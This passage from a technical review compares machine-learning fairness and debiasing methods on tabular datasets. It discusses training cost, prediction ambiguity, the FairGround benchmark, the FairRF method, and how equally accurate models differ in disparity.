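| HSIC | 2 min | 9 min 50 s | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Prejudice remover | 2 min | 10 min | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| LAFTR | 1 min 50 s | 9 min 30 s | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 1 min 40 s | 7 min 50 s | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

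For demographic parity, the gap penalty takes no longer than ordinary training, so it is a sensible first choice among these methods. The slower methods add at most about 60% to training time, far less than exponentiated gradient added in Cruz and Hardt's study.

Debiasing usually raised ambiguity, the share of people who get different answers from different networks of the same type. On Adult, ambiguity was 17% for ordinary networks and 47% for adversarial debiasing. The prejudice remover had lower ambiguity than ordinary networks on COMPAS but nearly three times as much on ACSIncome.

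Ambiguity counts a person as affected if even one model disagrees, so adding models to the comparison can never lower it. The 0.93 for ordinary networks on COMPAS therefore means that at least one model disagreed on 93% of people, not that 93% of predictions are close to random. Cooper and colleagues' self-consistency is a better measure of how arbitrary a prediction is, because it takes account of how many models disagree.

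### Forty-four datasets

All of these studies use a few familiar datasets. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets ranging from 118 rows to 3.2 million. Combining the datasets with their protected attributes gave 136 scenarios. In each scenario, they ran seven debiasing methods and an ordinary logistic regression on five seeds with different splits, for a total of 5,440 models.

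They recorded how much each method changed balanced accuracy, F1, the equalized-odds gap and the demographic parity gap compared with the logistic regression. Many of the changes were 0.01 or less, so the methods often had almost no effect. When they did have an effect, smaller gaps often came with worse predictions.

Learning fair representations, the grid-search reduction and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their ranks varied widely and no method was consistently best. All three had drawbacks. For example, learning fair representations sometimes failed to converge or gave everyone the same label, and adversarial debiasing often reduced the gap while greatly lowering performance.

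The total of 5,440 allows only one setting per method in each run. The rankings therefore compare single operating points, and a method can rank well on fairness because its default setting is strong. A sweep might show that two methods with very different ranks have the same frontier. Simson and colleagues call the results illustrative and don't present them as a definitive benchmark.

To find which properties of a dataset predict a method's effect, they also trained a random forest for each method on computed properties of the scenarios. In predicting the change in the equalized-odds gap, one property was influential for every method: how well the other columns predict the protected attribute. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. For adversarial debiasing, the shares of yes-or-no and whole-number columns mattered more.

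An importance score shows that the forest used a property, but not whether a higher value of that property helps or hurts the method. Many of the 136 scenarios also come from the same tables, so unless the forest is tested on entirely new datasets, its predictions may partly depend on recognising tables from its training data.

FairGround is still useful for choosing test data. Simson and colleagues selected one group of five scenarios and another of 22, keeping the correlation between debiasing effects across scenarios as weak as possible. Doing well on all five is a more varied test of a method than doing well on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. But because they selected for weak correlation, rankings will look less stable on these groups than on a random sample of datasets.

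### A new method and its rivals

d'Alosio and Moussa (2026), in *FairRF*, describe a method that searches over the settings of a random forest and over the share of protected-attribute values to flip in the training data. The search aims for high accuracy and a small demographic parity gap, and returns a set of non-dominated forests. The evaluation covers eight single-attribute scenarios and three with combined attributes, with 20 repeats and 26 baselines.

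When FairRF was compared with established methods, the best method depended on the fairness metric. Reweighing with logistic regression contributed the most non-dominated results for demographic parity. Equalized-odds postprocessing with a random forest did best for average odds, and no method was clearly best for equal true positive rates. FairRF was more consistent across metrics, particularly when performance was measured by accuracy.

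The average-odds result needs careful interpretation because the formula in the paper is the signed version of the metric. d'Alosio and Moussa also average the results of all the forests from each FairRF run into one point, which may not match any single forest.

The comparison with tuned ordinary models is easier to interpret. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, FairRF averaged 85.6% accuracy with a demographic parity gap of 0.164, while a tuned random forest had 84.1% and 0.191. FairRF was better on both measures, but most of the gap remained. The paper describes the search as scoring candidates on validation rows in one place and on the test set in another. If the search used the test set, the results are too favourable.

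### How far equally accurate models differ

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studied how much disparity can vary among models of nearly the same accuracy, which affects all these rankings. It used German Credit, Adult and a health dataset with 184,308 records.

They treat a model as a list of yes-or-no answers for N people, so there are 2ᴺ possible models. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i is positive. The most accurate model says "yes" whenever pᵢ is above 0.5. Changing its answer for some people lowers expected accuracy by

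(1/N) × Σ |2pᵢ − 1|, summed over the people whose answers change.

Changing predictions near the decision threshold reduces accuracy only slightly. If someone has a 0.52 probability of a positive outcome, switching the prediction from "yes" to "no" lowers the chance of being right from 52% to 48%. Switching 100 such predictions in a table of 1,000 people adds four expected errors and lowers expected accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

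Dai and colleagues aim to close the demographic parity gap with as little loss of accuracy as possible. They change "yes" to "no" for scores just above 0.5 in the group with more positives, and "no" to "yes" for scores just below 0.5 in the other group. This is the same as setting a separate threshold for each group. Their fairest model uses thresholding, which is consistent with Cruz and Hardt's result and with Wilms and Heitz's finding on Adult.

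Removing the gap completely required giving up less than half a point of accuracy on German Credit and the health data, and slightly more than two points on Adult. Models drawn at random from those within the same accuracy limit were much less fair than those found by deliberate search. On German Credit with a two-point limit, taking the fairest of 40 random models would reduce the gap by about 46%, whereas a deliberate search could remove it with a loss of less than half a point.

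These figures are probably optimistic. Dai and colleagues computed both accuracy and disparity by treating estimated probabilities as true. Their set of possible models also includes many that no learning algorithm would produce, so drawing from it at random is different from retraining with a new seed. On the health data, choosing the fairest model worked better when they sampled only logistic regressions than when they sampled from the full set.

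Models with similar accuracy can also make different decisions for many people. A randomly chosen model within two percentage points of the best accuracy disagreed with the most accurate model for 12% of people on German Credit, 7% on Adult and 5% on the health data. Removing the gap on German Credit changed the decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men.

Like Das and Dooley's results, these differences make a smaller gap at the same accuracy weak evidence for a new training algorithm.

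### Disagreements that come from design

The studies differ in what they allowed each method to do.

| Study | Settings tried | Group-specific thresholds | Main verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Default settings for the traditional models | Only through reject option classification | Fairway leads most often, in 30% of scenarios |
| Han and colleagues | 10 to 15 control values, one training set-up per dataset | No | HSIC |
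| Ganesh and colleagues | Three control values, seven training set-ups per dataset | No | Several methods are competitive |
| Simson and colleagues | One per method | Yes, on logistic regression | No stable ranking |
| Cruz and Hardt | 50 random draws per pairing | Yes, on the most accurate scores | Thresholds match or beat the rest |

The choice of fairness metric accounts for much of the disagreement. In Chen and colleagues' study, learning fair representations had the best average rank on demographic parity but ranked 15th of 17 on differences in overall error rates. Reject option classification is an even clearer example, because its variants differ only in the metric they target. The variant aimed at demographic parity worsened both accuracy and the demographic parity gap in 1.3% of runs, but it worsened both accuracy and the average odds gap in 22.6% of runs.

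HSIC's lead is also compatible with Ganesh and colleagues' reply. HSIC can be best at one training set-up in a plot dominated by large datasets and still lose its lead when the batch size or the dataset changes. Pooled results show which method to try first on an unknown dataset, provided that the pool resembles the datasets people will use, but they don't show which method is best on COMPAS.

The in-processing studies don't contradict Cruz and Hardt either. Han and colleagues chose methods that don't need the protected attribute at decision time, so their ranking is most relevant to people who can't use group-specific thresholds.

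Tuning the ordinary model also matters beyond tabular data. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that a well-tuned ordinary model matched or sometimes beat specialised methods on image data, and that no method dominated on all datasets. However, the study selected the ordinary models by their distance from an ideal point and the debiased models by a different rule, and the profession-prediction example showed that the selection rule alone can change which method comes out best.

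### Disagreements that remain

The findings on adversarial debiasing are the hardest to reconcile. Han and colleagues found it erratic, and Ganesh and colleagues found that it changed more individual predictions than most methods, yet it often ranked well in FairGround, by Simson and colleagues. Different implementations may explain the conflict. Han and colleagues used gradient reversal, while Simson and colleagues cite the original method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, which uses a different update. Running both versions on the same splits, with the same network and control values, would test this explanation.

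It is also unclear how far tuning can close the gap between methods. Ganesh and colleagues showed that the best method on Adult changes with the training settings, but the way they selected runs favors lucky results. It would be better to choose each method's settings on validation data and then compare the methods on fresh splits of a large dataset such as ACSIncome, where paired runs can detect a difference of about half a point. HSIC's apparent weakness on small datasets needs a similar test, which would involve training it on samples of different sizes from one large dataset, varying the batch size separately, and using the same large test set throughout.
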